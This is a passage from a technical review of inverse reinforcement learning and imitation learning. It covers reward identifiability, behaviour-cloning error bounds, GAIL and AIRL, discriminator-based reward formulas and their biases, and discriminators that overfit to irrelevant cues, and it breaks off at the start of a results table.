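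In another comparison, with 1,000 trajectories, the researchers also used the log-probability itself as the reward. Its correlation with the true reward was 0.37, compared with 0.72 for GenPQR, although both came from the same estimated policy. The researchers had estimated that policy with adversarial IRL, which trains a discriminator. When they used a plain action classifier instead, GenPQR's error fell from 0.63 to 0.37. Switching from DeepPQR to GenPQR had reduced the error less, from 0.79 to 0.63. Using boosted decision trees instead of neural networks for the regression raised the error to 1.07.

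The last experiment added a second set of trajectories, which came from the same policy as the demonstrations and recorded states and noisy rewards but no actions. The average reward in each state gives g(s), with the expert's own policy as μ. In a version with 20 actions, 100 extra trajectories made no clear difference, but 5,000 lowered GenPQR's error from 0.443 to 0.210. DeepPQR, which cannot use such data, had an error of 2.253. GenPQR's gain depends on observed rewards, so it does not show that demonstrations alone can do as well.

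All these experiments favour recovery because the simulated expert follows the maximum-entropy model and the anchor's real reward is 0, as the normalisation assumes. If that reward were not 0, GenPQR would still return a reward that explained the behaviour, but it would be the wrong one.

### When the exact reward matters

An incorrect reward is often good enough for comparing policies. Shaping lowers the value of every policy from a given state by the same Φ(s), so the difference in value between any two policies stays the same. Van der Laan and colleagues conclude that anyone comparing policies can use the log-probability as the reward and skip the normalisation, provided that the dynamics (the probabilities of each next state) and the discount factor do not change.

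A small change in the discount factor can break this equivalence. Shaping the original corridor reward of 1 for entering cell 4 with Φ = −10 in the first three cells gives a reward of 1 for every step that stays in those cells and 11 for entering cell 4. At gamma = 0.9, an agent in cell 3 gets 11 for finishing and 10 for wandering forever, so finishing is better by 1, as it was before shaping. If gamma rises to 0.91 and the shaped reward stays the same, wandering is worth 1 / 0.09 = 11.1, which is more than the 11 for finishing, so the agent never finishes.

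Changed dynamics cause a similar problem. In the original corridor, a reward for entering cell 4 is the same as a reward for choosing "right" in cell 3. Suppose someone then swaps the controls, so that "right" moves the agent left. An agent rewarded for entering cell 4 learns to choose "left" and reaches the goal, while an agent rewarded for choosing "right" in cell 3 keeps returning to that cell to choose it again. GenPQR cannot determine which reward is correct, because its rewards depend on the state and action but not on the next state.

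Skalse and Abate prove that demonstrations from one environment never guarantee a reward that works under different dynamics, and that the same holds for a different discount factor wherever actions affect what happens next. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale where 0 means they rank all policies the same way and 1 means they rank them in opposite order. Rewards that fit a given expert can be 1 apart in the new environment, even if that environment differs only slightly from the original.

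Extra assumptions or data can narrow the set of rewards that fit the demonstrations. Adversarial IRL is guaranteed to recover the true reward when, among other conditions, transitions are deterministic and the reward depends only on the state. Demonstrations from several environments also help.

### Classifying candidate rewards

Demonstrations fit many rewards, so Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, propose testing candidate rewards instead of looking for a single one. In this approach, which they call "IRL classification", the classifier takes a whole reward function as input and labels it compatible or incompatible with the expert.

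For each candidate reward function, the method computes the expert's shortfall, which is how much less reward the expert collects than the best policy would. A candidate is compatible if the shortfall is no larger than a chosen threshold. SCIRL's error bound limits a similar shortfall. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) illustrates compatibility with an expert who can eat a muffin, a cake or a soup, and chooses the muffin.

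| Candidate | Muffin | Cake | Soup | Expert's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.99 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |

None of the three reward functions makes the muffin the best choice, so a strict test would reject them all. A threshold of 0.05 accepts A and C and rejects B. A and C disagree completely about cake and soup, but watching someone eat a muffin provides no evidence about either.

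The test has the usual ambiguity, and Lazzati and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot identify the true reward. A reward of 0 for everything has no shortfall, so it always passes. Dividing candidate B by 100 reduces its shortfall to 0.01, so it passes too. The threshold therefore means little unless the candidates have comparable scales.

CATY-IRL first explores the environment without any reward to learn where actions lead. Given a candidate reward function, it estimates the expert's total reward by adding up the candidate's rewards along each demonstration and averaging the sums. It estimates the best possible total by planning with the exploration data, subtracts the expert's total from it, and compares the difference with the threshold.

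Because shortfalls are estimated with error, the choice of threshold is between risking the acceptance of incompatible rewards and risking the rejection of compatible ones. Suppose the intended threshold is 0.10 and the estimates are accurate to within 0.02. A working threshold of 0.12 accepts every compatible reward but may also accept incompatible ones with shortfalls of up to 0.14. A working threshold of 0.08 accepts no incompatible reward but may reject compatible ones with shortfalls above 0.06.

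Testing candidate rewards one at a time takes less data than finding every reward that makes the expert optimal. Lazzati and colleagues show that finding them all can require at least one expert sample per state, even when rewards and transitions are linear in known features, because a different expert action in a single unseen state would change the set of rewards. In the same linear setting, the amount of data needed by CATY-IRL, which tests candidates individually, depends on the number of features and not on the number of states. Their 2024 paper proves both results but includes no experiments.

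The 2025 version also handles imperfect experts. The modeller states a range for the expert's true shortfall, such as 0.1 to 0.3, and the method measures how far the expert's shortfall under each candidate reward lies outside that range. A reward of 0 for everything gives a shortfall of 0, which is 0.1 below the range, so it no longer passes automatically when the threshold is small.

### A wrong model of the expert

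Everything so far assumes that the modeller knows how the expert's choices depend on the reward. Skalse and Abate (*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2022) ask which errors in that assumption are harmless, given unlimited data. They study perfect, maximum-entropy and "Boltzmann-rational" experts. Like a maximum-entropy expert, a Boltzmann-rational expert chooses actions with probabilities proportional to the exponential of their Q-values, but it uses the ordinary Q-values of the best policy, with no entropy bonus.

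The Boltzmann model is the most robust to errors about how the expert behaves. The reward it produces has the correct best policies whenever the real expert chooses the best actions most often and every other action at least occasionally. For the reward to rank all policies correctly, the model must be right about everything except how noisy the expert is. The maximum-entropy model must likewise be right about everything except the weight of the entropy bonus. The model of a perfect expert is not robust to any error.

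Mistaking a maximum-entropy expert for a Boltzmann-rational one can reverse which action seems better. Suppose a maximum-entropy expert gets a reward of 1 for finishing the corridor and 0 otherwise, with gamma at 0.9. In cell 3 it goes left about 99% of the time, because the entropy bonuses from staying in the corridor are worth more than the goal. A modeller who assumed the expert was Boltzmann-rational would wrongly infer that left was the better action.

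None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics. Skalse and Abate proved in 2024 that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee nearly correct policies, although they had expected in 2022 that it would. A small change in the discount factor can change the best policy, as moving from 0.9 to 0.91 did in the corridor. They find this sensitivity surprising because researchers typically choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily. For human experts there may be no correct value, since hyperbolic discounting often fits people's preferences over delayed rewards better than a constant discount factor does.

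These are worst-case results, and knowing more about the reward can rule out the worst cases. If only one transition has a nonzero reward, as in the corridor, the discount factor doesn't affect which policies are best, so getting it wrong does no harm. Skalse and Abate also prove that an arbitrarily small error in the estimated policy can lead to a completely wrong reward. Their proof relies on rewards so close to zero that the expert hardly cares what happens, and they suggest excluding such rewards by setting a minimum size. They cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), who found that wrong models of human behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that more accurate models reduce these errors.

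## Estimating a reward compared with copying the expert's actions

Inferring a reward from demonstrations requires making assumptions about how the expert chooses actions, then training a policy on the inferred reward. Behaviour cloning skips both steps. The value of this extra work depends on how serious a cloned policy's mistakes would be and whether a learned reward would prevent them.

### What a clone's mistakes cost

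A classifier that is wrong in 1% of the expert's states can lose far more than 1% of the reward when it controls an agent. One mistake can take the agent to states that the expert never visits, where the classifier has had no training.

In *Relating Reinforcement Learning Performance to Classification Performance*, Langford and Zadrozny (2005) worked out how such errors add up in ordinary reinforcement learning, where rewards are known. They split a task of T steps into T classification problems. The first classifier picks the first action on the assumption that the best policy takes over afterwards. The second picks the next action, given the first classifier's choice, and so on. The rewards lost through the individual classifiers' errors add up exactly to the reward the whole policy loses.

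This result weights each mistake by how much reward it loses, which demonstrations do not record. In the corridor, going left loses 0.081 in cell 1 and 0.19 in cell 3, but each counts as one wrong label in a clone's training data. Langford and Zadrozny suggest that a person could supply the missing information by guiding the agent, though the work grows with the square of the number of steps.

In 2010, Syed and Schapire, in *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*, analysed a learner that only watches. They train one classifier per time step and assume that each disagrees with the expert at most a share e of the time. For an episode of H steps with rewards between 0 and R_max, the clone's loss, meaning the expert's expected total reward minus the clone's, has two upper bounds:

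loss ≤ 2 × √e × H² × R_max

loss ≤ 4 × e × H³ × R_max + the expert's own shortfall from the best policy

Halving the first bound requires cutting the error to a quarter of its value. If the expert has no shortfall, halving the error is enough to halve the second bound. Good experts are easier to copy because an optimal expert picks at random between two actions only when they are equally good. A clone that always takes one of them therefore loses nothing, even though it disagrees with the expert half the time.

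Both bounds are informative only when the classifier is very accurate. No policy can lose more than H × R_max, and with an optimal expert both bounds fall below that only when e is less than 1/(4H²). For a 100-step task, this means fewer than one mistake in 40,000 decisions.

Piot, Geist and Pietquin, in *Learning from Demonstrations* (2013), proved a bound for tasks with discounting and no fixed end:

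average loss ≤ 2 × C × R_max × e_c / (1 − gamma)²

Here e_c is the classification error and R_max is the largest absolute reward. The coverage constant C compares how often the expert goes on to visit each state with how often that state appears in the data. C is 1 if the data come from the expert's long-run behaviour. One factor of 1 / (1 − gamma) arises because a single mistake can affect all later rewards, and the other because the clone can make a mistake at any step.

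With rewards between −1 and 1, C = 1 and gamma = 0.99, an error of 1% gives a bound of 2 × 0.01 / 0.0001 = 200, which is uninformative because the values of any two policies can differ by at most 200. An error of 0.1% lowers the bound to 20. When C is 1, the bound is informative only if the error is below 1 − gamma.

### Does estimating a reward only add error?

Piot and colleagues compared this result with the bound for SCIRL, which trains an action classifier whose weights also define a reward. If SCIRL's feature expectations are exact and its coverage constant is 1, the two bounds have the same form. Errors in the feature expectations raise SCIRL's bound, and its constant can exceed 1 even when the cloning constant is 1. Piot and colleagues concluded that, in theory, estimating a reward only adds error.

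The bounds do not support that conclusion. An upper bound limits how badly a method can do, so a method with a higher bound may still do better in practice. The two bounds also measure different losses:

| | Policies compared | Reward used to compare them |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning bound | the expert and the clone | any reward, including the true one |
| SCIRL bound | the best policy for the learned reward and the expert | the learned reward |

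Cloning therefore has a weak guarantee for the true reward, while SCIRL has none. This is a reason to test SCIRL carefully, but it does not show that SCIRL performs worse.

The comparison also leaves out the main potential advantage of a reward, which is that it can guide an agent in states the demonstrations don't cover. Suppose the only demonstration in the corridor starts in cell 3 and goes right. A clone has no data for cells 1 and 2, so it has to guess there. An agent that infers a reward for reaching cell 4, and knows the layout of the corridor, can plan a route from any cell.

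### One hundred random problems

Piot and colleagues tested the theory on 100 randomly generated decision problems, each with 50 to 100 states and 5 to 10 actions. Each action led to one of 2 to 5 possible next states, and gamma was 0.99. The methods learned from a single expert trajectory of 50 to 500 steps, and the researchers repeated each test with 100 datasets per problem. They measured the share of the expert's value that each method lost, averaged over all starting states.

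The researchers compared a large-margin action classifier, SCIRL and relative entropy IRL, and repeated the experiment with three kinds of true reward. Relative entropy IRL also received 50 random trajectories of 10 steps.

| True reward | How they generated it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | a random number for every state and action | the classifier did best as the data grew |
| Sparse | zero for at least 98% of state-action pairs, and random numbers between 0 and 1 for the rest | both IRL methods improved, while the classifier got slightly worse and struggled with short demonstrations |
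| State-only | a random number for each state, whatever the action | both IRL methods beat the classifier |

Piot and colleagues suggest that a dense reward makes the future less important. A wrong action does little harm because similar rewards are available in the next state, while an IRL method has many separate rewards to estimate. With a sparse or state-only reward, the value of an action depends more on where it leads, which the classifier ignores. They acknowledge that they have no proof of this explanation.

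The IRL methods also had information that the classifier never received, because the researchers used each problem's exact dynamics to turn a learned reward into a policy. The classifier had a separate score for every state and action, so it had no basis for choosing an action in states missing from the trajectory, yet the test weighted all starting states equally. Some of IRL's advantage may therefore come from knowing the dynamics. Recorded transitions let the same researchers' penalised classifier do best on similar problems without an explicit reward, which supports this reading. With dense rewards, however, the IRL methods lost even though they had the dynamics.

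### When the dynamics change

An agent with a reward can retrain when its environment changes, but a clone's policy is fixed. To test this, Piot and colleagues altered each problem 50 times, changing the probabilities of the next states but not which states each action could reach. The classifier kept its old policy, while the IRL methods used their learned rewards to compute new policies for the new dynamics. For comparison, they also ran the expert's original policy, which is what a perfect clone would follow.

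With dense rewards, the exact copy still did well after the change, and the classifier remained the better choice. With sparse rewards and enough demonstrations, the IRL methods beat the exact copy, so better copying could not have matched them. They also beat it with state-only rewards, and needed less data.

These results don't contradict Skalse and Abate's proof about changed dynamics, because the proof concerns the worst case and the experiment averaged over random, fairly mild changes. Swapping the controls in the corridor would not have been among these changes, because it alters where each action can lead.

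### Longer episodes

The older bounds suggest that cloning gets much worse as episodes get longer. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this is often avoidable. Their clone minimises cross-entropy, as language models and many robot policies do. For an expert that always takes the same action in the same situation, they prove that, with probability at least 1 − delta,

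loss ≤ 8 × R × log(2N / delta) / n

Total reward in an episode lies between 0 and R, N is the number of policies the learner chooses from, and n is the number of demonstrated episodes. Episode length does not appear in the bound, so with R = 1, N = 1,000,000, n = 10,000 and delta = 0.05, the bound is 0.014 for episodes of ten steps or ten thousand.

The proof counts episodes in which the clone departs from the expert, instead of counting individual mistakes. If 1% of episodes contain a departure, the clone loses at most 1% of R, however bad the consequences. An error rate of 1% per step is less informative because, over 100 steps, it could mean that one episode in a hundred is wrong throughout or that every episode contains one mistake. A bound based on that rate has to allow for the second case. Counting episodes also removes the problem of unfamiliar states, because the clone and the expert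 visit the same states until they first disagree. The probability of a disagreement is therefore the same whichever of them is in control.

The number of steps can still matter indirectly. If every step can earn a reward of 1, R equals the number of steps and the bound grows in proportion to it. Log N also grows with the number of steps if the learner fits a separate policy for each one, but not if it uses one network for all of them. The bound requires the expert's policy to be among the candidates. If the expert chooses actions at random, the loss may shrink only with the square root of the number of demonstrations.

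Foster and colleagues also prove that when each step can earn a reward, no method can improve on their rate for every set of policies, even if it knows the dynamics or can ask the expert questions. Knowing the dynamics therefore doesn't always help with long episodes, although they cite earlier proofs that it does in particular settings.

In their experiments, the clone's loss did not grow with episode length on a simulated walking task or an Atari game, after they scaled the rewards to keep the expert's total constant. On a task of closing brackets in the right order, both the loss and the complexity of the required policy grew with episode length. The clones had the same network architecture as the experts, so an exact copy was always possible in principle.

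### Experts that are hard to copy

A robot may have to imitate a person who sees things its cameras miss. Foster and colleagues show that if even the best candidate policy disagrees with the expert at some rate per step, the loss can include that rate times R times the number of steps, no matter how many demonstrations there are.

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows how cross-entropy can make this worse by selecting the wrong policy. In its example, one policy fails badly at every step on a rare input, and another is slightly wrong on a much more common one. Because cross-entropy adds up the first policy's failures over the whole episode, it selects the second, which is further from the expert overall. The gap between the two policies grows with episode length, and more data does not close it. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection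 Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) describes a related difficulty in continuous control, where fitting the demonstrations ensures agreement with the expert only near the demonstrated trajectories. The paper also suggests that some dependence on length may be unavoidable.

Noise in the demonstrations can be an even bigger problem. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) study an expert whose intended action is replaced by noise with some probability at each step. The learner has to perform as well as the expert would without the noise. If each action has a 10% chance of being replaced, only about one in 38,000 demonstrations of 100 steps is free of noise. They prove that the number of demonstrations needed can grow exponentially with episode length, even if the learner knows exactly what the noise is like.

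The requirement grows only polynomially if the learner can run its own policy and ask the noisy expert what to do in the states it reaches. In an experiment on adding 31 numbers modulo 7, with 20% noise, this training did much better than cloning recorded answers. Sriraman and colleagues did not test a learned reward, but their results support asking the expert for more labels when possible, which may be simpler than estimating a reward.

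### Simple rewards and simple policies

Even a perfect expert can be hard to copy if there are many right answers. For example, it may be easy to define a correct solution to a maths problem but very hard to predict which solution a particular student will write. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore assumes that the true reward belongs to a small known set and lets the expert choose among correct answers in any way. The paper treats each answer as a single action, so there are no later steps to plan for.

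Suppose there are two answers, A and B, and two candidate rewards. Only A is correct under the first reward, and both answers are correct under the second. The first reward is the true one, and the expert always answers A, so both rewards fit every demonstration. A learner that maximises likelihood over all the policies allowed by either reward will answer A to questions it has seen, but it may answer B to new ones. Joshi and colleagues prove that its accuracy can be arbitrarily close to zero. The learner could have avoided this by always answering A, which is correct under both rewards.

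Their method finds such answers by weighted voting:

1. Give every candidate reward a weight of 1.
2. For each question, choose the answer with the greatest total weight among the rewards that count it as correct.
3. After seeing the expert's answer, set the weight of every reward that counts it as wrong to zero.
4. Double the weight of every remaining reward that counts the learner's own answer as wrong.

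With 1,000 candidate rewards, the learner makes at most nine mistakes, even though it never finds out whether its own answer was correct. It always chooses the answer with the most weight, so step 4 never adds more weight than step 3 removes, and the total never exceeds 1,000. The true reward's weight starts at 1 and doubles with each mistake, so a tenth mistake would raise it to 1,024, which is more than the total can be. Without the doubling, the method can make hundreds of mistakes.

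*A Multiplicative Weights Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) proposed a similar method for tasks with many steps and showed that its policy may be substantially better than the expert's. Joshi and colleagues improve the guarantee for good experts in the single-answer case. Their algorithm needs a weight for every candidate reward, so it is impractical when the candidates are all the possible settings of a large neural network.

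*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) relates maximum-entropy IRL to cloning the expert's actions. With unlimited data, or with limited data and deterministic dynamics, fitting a reward is equivalent to cloning with only the policies that the candidate rewards can produce. Conversely, cloning with any set of policies is equivalent to IRL with the policies' log-probabilities as the candidate rewards.

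The better method is therefore the one whose candidates describe the expert more simply. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour favour IRL when a reward with a few features explains the expert but the policy is hard to write as a simple model, and cloning when the policy is simple and no candidate reward would produce it. This fits the 2013 experiments, where a state-only reward had at most 100 numbers and a dense one had 250 to 1,000. If the true reward is among the candidates, IRL can also come close to the expert's performance without reproducing everything the expert does. These results are theoretical and don't account for the computation needed to get a policy from the reward.

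Training on a learned reward requires a simulator, access to the environment or recordings that include non-expert actions, and this requirement often determines which method to use. If none of these is available, cloning is usually the safer choice. Otherwise, a learned reward is most likely to help if it is simple enough to learn and either the dynamics will change or the agent will often start in states that the demonstrations leave out.

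## Telling demonstrations from the learner's behaviour

A discriminator classifies steps as the expert's or the learner's, and gives a reward that changes as the learner improves. The discriminator's best possible output shows what that reward measures.

### The best possible discriminator

Suppose the training data contain equal numbers of steps from the expert and the learner. For a given state and action, let p_E be the share of the expert's steps that consist of this pair, and p_L the share of the learner's. With continuous states or actions, these shares become probability densities. If the discriminator gives the pair a probability D of coming from the expert, the pair adds this much to the cross-entropy:

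−p_E × log D − p_L × log(1 − D)

The slope with respect to D is zero when p_E / D = p_L / (1 − D), so the best prediction is

D = p_E / (p_E + p_L)

The odds D / (1 − D) then equal the density ratio p_E / p_L. *Rank2Reward* (Yang, Tjia and colleagues, 2024) uses this identity to compare robot behaviour with videos of a task. The log-odds are log(p_E / p_L).

In the corridor, a learner that picks left or right at random takes 12 steps on average to reach cell 4. Only one of those steps is "right from cell 3", so p_L for that step is 1/12, while p_E is 1/3. The density ratio is 4 and its logarithm is 1.39. The table gives the log-odds for three learners.

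| Step | Random learner | Goes right 90% of the time | Matches the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| right from cell 1 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0 |
| right from cell 2 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0 |
| right from cell 3 | 1.39 | 0.18 | 0 |

In the first column, the reward rises towards cell 4 only because a random learner rarely gets that far, so the rise doesn't show that the discriminator has found the goal. The expert never goes left, so the log-odds of going left are minus infinity for the first two learners, though a real network would output a large negative number instead. In the last column, neither the expert nor the learner goes left, so the data don't determine the output for that action.

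### Alternating training

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, turned this comparison into a training method, GAIL, which repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its states and actions.
2. Adjust the discriminator so that it better separates these records from the demonstrations.
3. Adjust the policy by reinforcement learning, with −log(1 − D) as the reward.

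In their paper, D is the probability that a pair came from the learner, the reverse of the convention here. The discriminator's lowest possible loss measures how similar the two sets of behaviour are. It is log 2 per example if they are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. Training the policy raises this minimum, which reduces the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between them.

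Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. On the humanoid task, GAIL matched the expert with every number of demonstrations they tried, while behaviour cloning never got above 60% of the expert's score. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on a simple reaching task. The test conditions favoured GAIL, because each demonstration contained only about 50 steps, spread out over the episode. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) thinned their demonstrations in the same way to make imitation harder, and note in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that cloning is competitive with GAIL when it gets the full trajectories.

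GAIL also needs many steps in the environment, up to 25 million. Kostrikov and colleagues cut this number by a factor of about ten by storing and reusing the learner's past behaviour. Their discriminator therefore compares the expert with a mixture of all earlier policies instead of the current one.

### A signal that vanishes

When the learner matches the expert, p_E equals p_L and the best discriminator outputs one half for every step they take. Training aims for this result, but the log-odds reward is then zero for all of these steps. *Discriminator Soft Actor Critic* treats a log-odds reward near zero as a sign that imitation is complete.

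A saved discriminator may also be useless for training a new agent. The new agent starts out making mistakes that the old learner had stopped making by the end of its training, so the last rounds contain no examples of them. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) calls GAIL's discriminator unsuitable as a reward for this reason. Storing old behaviour reduces the problem because the discriminator keeps training on early mistakes, but its output still depends on which policies' behaviour happened to be stored.

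Yang and colleagues add a second signal that doesn't vanish. They train a model on pairs of frames from expert videos to predict which frame came later, and use its output as a measure of progress. The reward multiplies this measure by a power of the density ratio. Once the learner matches the expert, the ratio is 1, so the reward equals the measure of progress. Until then, the ratio keeps the learner near states that appear in the videos, which are the only states the progress model was trained on.

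### Recovering a reward with AIRL

Fu and colleagues' method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), keeps GAIL's alternating training but gives the discriminator a special form:

D = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a|s))

Here π(a|s) is the learner's probability of choosing the action. The program can compute this, so training only has to fit f. The log-odds are f(s, a) − log π(a|s). A learner that maximises them is a maximum-entropy agent with f as its reward, because −log π(a|s) averages to the entropy of its choices.

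When the learner matches the expert, D is again one half, but now this requires exp(f(s, a)) to equal the expert's action probability. The function f therefore ends up as the log-probability of the expert's action and keeps its information after the discriminator's output has gone flat. Since this log-probability need not indicate the expert's goal, Fu and colleagues split f into two parts:

f(s, s') = g(s) + gamma × h(s') − h(s)

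The terms in h have the form of potential-based shaping, and g is meant to be the reward. With ideal training and a maximum-entropy expert, they prove that g equals the true reward plus a constant under three conditions:

- The true reward depends only on the state, as g does.
- Each action in a state always leads to the same next state.
- The environment is "decomposable". Two states count as linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, and chains of links must connect all the states.

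The corridor meets the last condition because going left from cell 1 leaves the agent in cell 1. Cell 1 can lead to cells 1 and 2, cell 2 to cells 1 and 3, and cell 3 to cells 2 and 4, so every cell is linked to the others. If the agent could only go right from cell 1, the odd cells would have no links to the even ones. Adding one amount to the reward in odd cells and a different amount in even cells would then leave the expert's behaviour unchanged, so g could not be determined.

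The leftover constant is harmless in a task that never ends, but it matters if the agent can end the episode. With the original corridor reward, finishing is worth 0.81 and wandering forever is worth 0. Adding 0.2 to the reward at every step raises the value of finishing to 1.35 and the value of wandering forever to 2, so the agent would avoid the goal.

In random environments with 16 states, AIRL with a state-only reward recovered the true reward. When f could also depend on the action, AIRL recovered a shaped version of the reward, and an agent trained on that version in an environment with new dynamics did little better than chance. Fu and colleagues saw a similar difference in a maze whose wall moved after training. The state-only reward led new agents to the goal, while the other learned rewards led them along the old path, which was now blocked.

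They also trained a four-legged robot to run, then disabled and shrank two of its legs. With the altered body, an agent trained on AIRL's state-only reward scored 130, GAIL's original policy scored −59, and an agent trained on the true reward scored 316. The learned reward was therefore useful, but much less so than the true one. Restricting the reward to states can also hurt ordinary imitation. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running task where the expert scored 1,811, the restriction lowered AIRL's score from 1,839 to 892.

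### Four ways to turn the output into a reward

Researchers who use a discriminator's output D directly must choose a formula for the reward. All four formulas in the table rise with D, so they rank single steps in the same order. They differ in sign, which affects whether the agent gets more reward from longer or shorter episodes. The last two columns give the discounted reward in the corridor if D is one half at every step.

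| Reward | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 | Walking to the goal | Wandering forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| log D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 | −1.88 | −6.93 |
| −log(1 − D) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 | 1.88 | 6.93 |
| log-odds | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.36 | 5 |

Under −log(1 − D), the three steps to the goal earn 0.693 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81) = 1.88, and wandering earns 0.693 / (1 − 0.9) = 6.93. The learner therefore avoids the goal, even though the discriminator outputs one half at every step. Under log D, every step has a negative reward, so the learner hurries to the goal, although the discriminator still doesn't favour any step. Using D itself as the reward creates the same bias as −log(1 − D). The log-odds are zero when D is one half, but Kostrikov and colleagues point out that they are mostly negative early in training, when the learner is easy to identify. The learner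 can then get more reward by ending the episode than by imitating the expert.

The bias remains even when the discriminator is optimal. In an example from Kostrikov and colleagues, the expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The learner goes from state 1 to state 2, back to state 1, to state 2 again and then to the goal. The optimal discriminator for this learner outputs 1/2 for the step from 1 to 2, 2/3 for the step to the goal and 0 for the step back. With −log(1 − D) as the reward and a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's route earns 1.78 and the detour earns 2.44. The step back earns nothing, but it lets the learner collect the reward for the first step twice.

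The bias can also make a method look better than it is. Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls, so any positive reward per step encourages it to stay upright. Kostrikov and colleagues trained an agent on Hopper using a discriminator that had not been trained and always output one half. Without demonstrations or reward learning, the agent reached about a third of the expert's score, more than behaviour cloning did.

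### Learning a reward for the end

These biases arise because the usual software gives a reward of 0 after an episode ends, whatever the discriminator would output there. Kostrikov and colleagues instead add an explicit end state, which the agent enters when the task finishes and never leaves. The discriminator sees this state in both the expert's data and the learner's, and gives it a reward like any other. If the last real step is at time T and the end state's reward is r_end, the return from that step is

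r(s_T, a_T) + gamma × r_end / (1 − gamma)

With D at one half everywhere, the end state in the corridor earns 0.693 per step under −log(1 − D). Finishing is now worth 1.88 for the walk plus 0.729 × 6.93 = 5.05 for the time afterwards, a total of 6.93, which is the same as wandering. Under log D, both are worth −6.93. The agent's preference now depends on what the discriminator has learned about the end state. If the expert finishes and the learner doesn't, the discriminator will associate that state with the expert. An output of 0.8 there would raise the value of finishing to 13.6 under −log(1 − D).

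In practice, Kostrikov and colleagues add recorded steps that lead from the end state back to itself, because using the formula instead made training less stable. They tested the change on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block as quickly as possible, or push one block next to another. With 600 human demonstrations and −log(1 − D) as the reward, the agent quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations when the end state was included, but failed completely without it.

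The log-odds reward also needs end states. In *Discriminator Soft Actor Critic without Extrinsic Rewards*, scores on Hopper and a two-legged walker dropped sharply during training until the researchers added end states. They added none to episodes cut short by a time limit.

### Comparing the formulas at scale

In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents on ten simulated control tasks, varying over 50 design choices at once. Without end states, the reward formula −log(1 − D) did much better than the others on tasks where good behaviour makes episodes longer. This advantage disappeared when end states were included, so much of the apparent imitation had come from the sign of the reward.

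After this correction, the best formula depended on who gave the demonstrations. The log-odds worked best when the expert was another trained agent, with log D only slightly behind. When the experts were people, −log(1 − D) worked best. Orsini and colleagues suggest that a bounded penalty may help when the learner cannot match the demonstrations exactly. A learner's average log-odds reward is the average of log(p_E / p_L) over its own behaviour, which falls without limit if the learner does something the expert never does. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, which corresponds to −log(1 − D), is never more than log 2. The agent could not match the human demonstrations exactly because people chose when to stop, while its episodes always lasted 200 steps. The human data covered only two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail, so the explanation needs more testing.

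Orsini and colleagues also found that rescaling the inputs often affected performance more than the choice of formula did, for better or worse. They found little benefit in starting from a cloned policy, because it quickly got worse when it trained against an untrained discriminator. Ho and Ermon had expected this starting point to speed up training considerably. AIRL's use of the learner's action probabilities lowered performance, mainly with an algorithm that reuses old behaviour. This is a drawback for imitation, though AIRL's purpose is to recover a reward that transfers.

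In another comparison of tuned methods, *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank, 2021) mainly recommends considering methods that don't train a policy against a discriminator, because such training is often unstable.

### Irrelevant cues

A discriminator can use any consistent difference to separate demonstrations from the learner's behaviour, even one unrelated to the task. *SeMAIL* (2023) gives an example in which the expert's and learner's videos of a simulated cheetah had different backgrounds. A discriminator that received all the visual information assigned the learner's behaviour a near-zero probability of being the expert's, whatever the learner did, so the learner got almost no guidance. When the discriminator received only information about the cheetah's body, its output was close to one half and the learner improved.

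The cue can be much less obvious than a background. In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) trained a simulated robot arm to lift a red block from camera images, using 100 human demonstrations. When they added two irrelevant blocks, the discriminator memorised the blocks' starting positions in all 100 demonstrations and classified any other arrangement as the learner's. It assigned these demonstrations a probability near 1 of being demonstrations, but assigned less than one half to 25 demonstrations left out of its training.

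Żołna and colleagues confirmed the cause by starting the learner's episodes from the block positions in the demonstrations, which made the positions useless as a cue, and the learner did much better. They argue that general methods against overfitting cannot solve the problem, because the discriminator needs the red block's position to judge the lifting. The problem also grows during training. As the learner improves, its behaviour looks more like the expert's, and irrelevant differences become the easiest way for the discriminator to tell the two apart.

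TRAIL takes the first ten frames of each episode from both the expert and the learner. Hardly any of the task has happened by then, so a discriminator that can tell these frames apart must be using irrelevant cues. Whenever its accuracy on them is one half or more, training reverses the loss for those frames, which pushes the discriminator to stop relying on the cues. TRAIL also ends the learner's episodes early when the discriminator's output stays high for ten steps. This keeps successes rare in the learner's data, where they would count as hidden positives.

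The table gives the approximate best scores, out of 200, in the first 12 hours of training. Both versions stop episodes early, so they differ only in their use of the early frames.

| Task | GAIL with early stopping | TRAIL |
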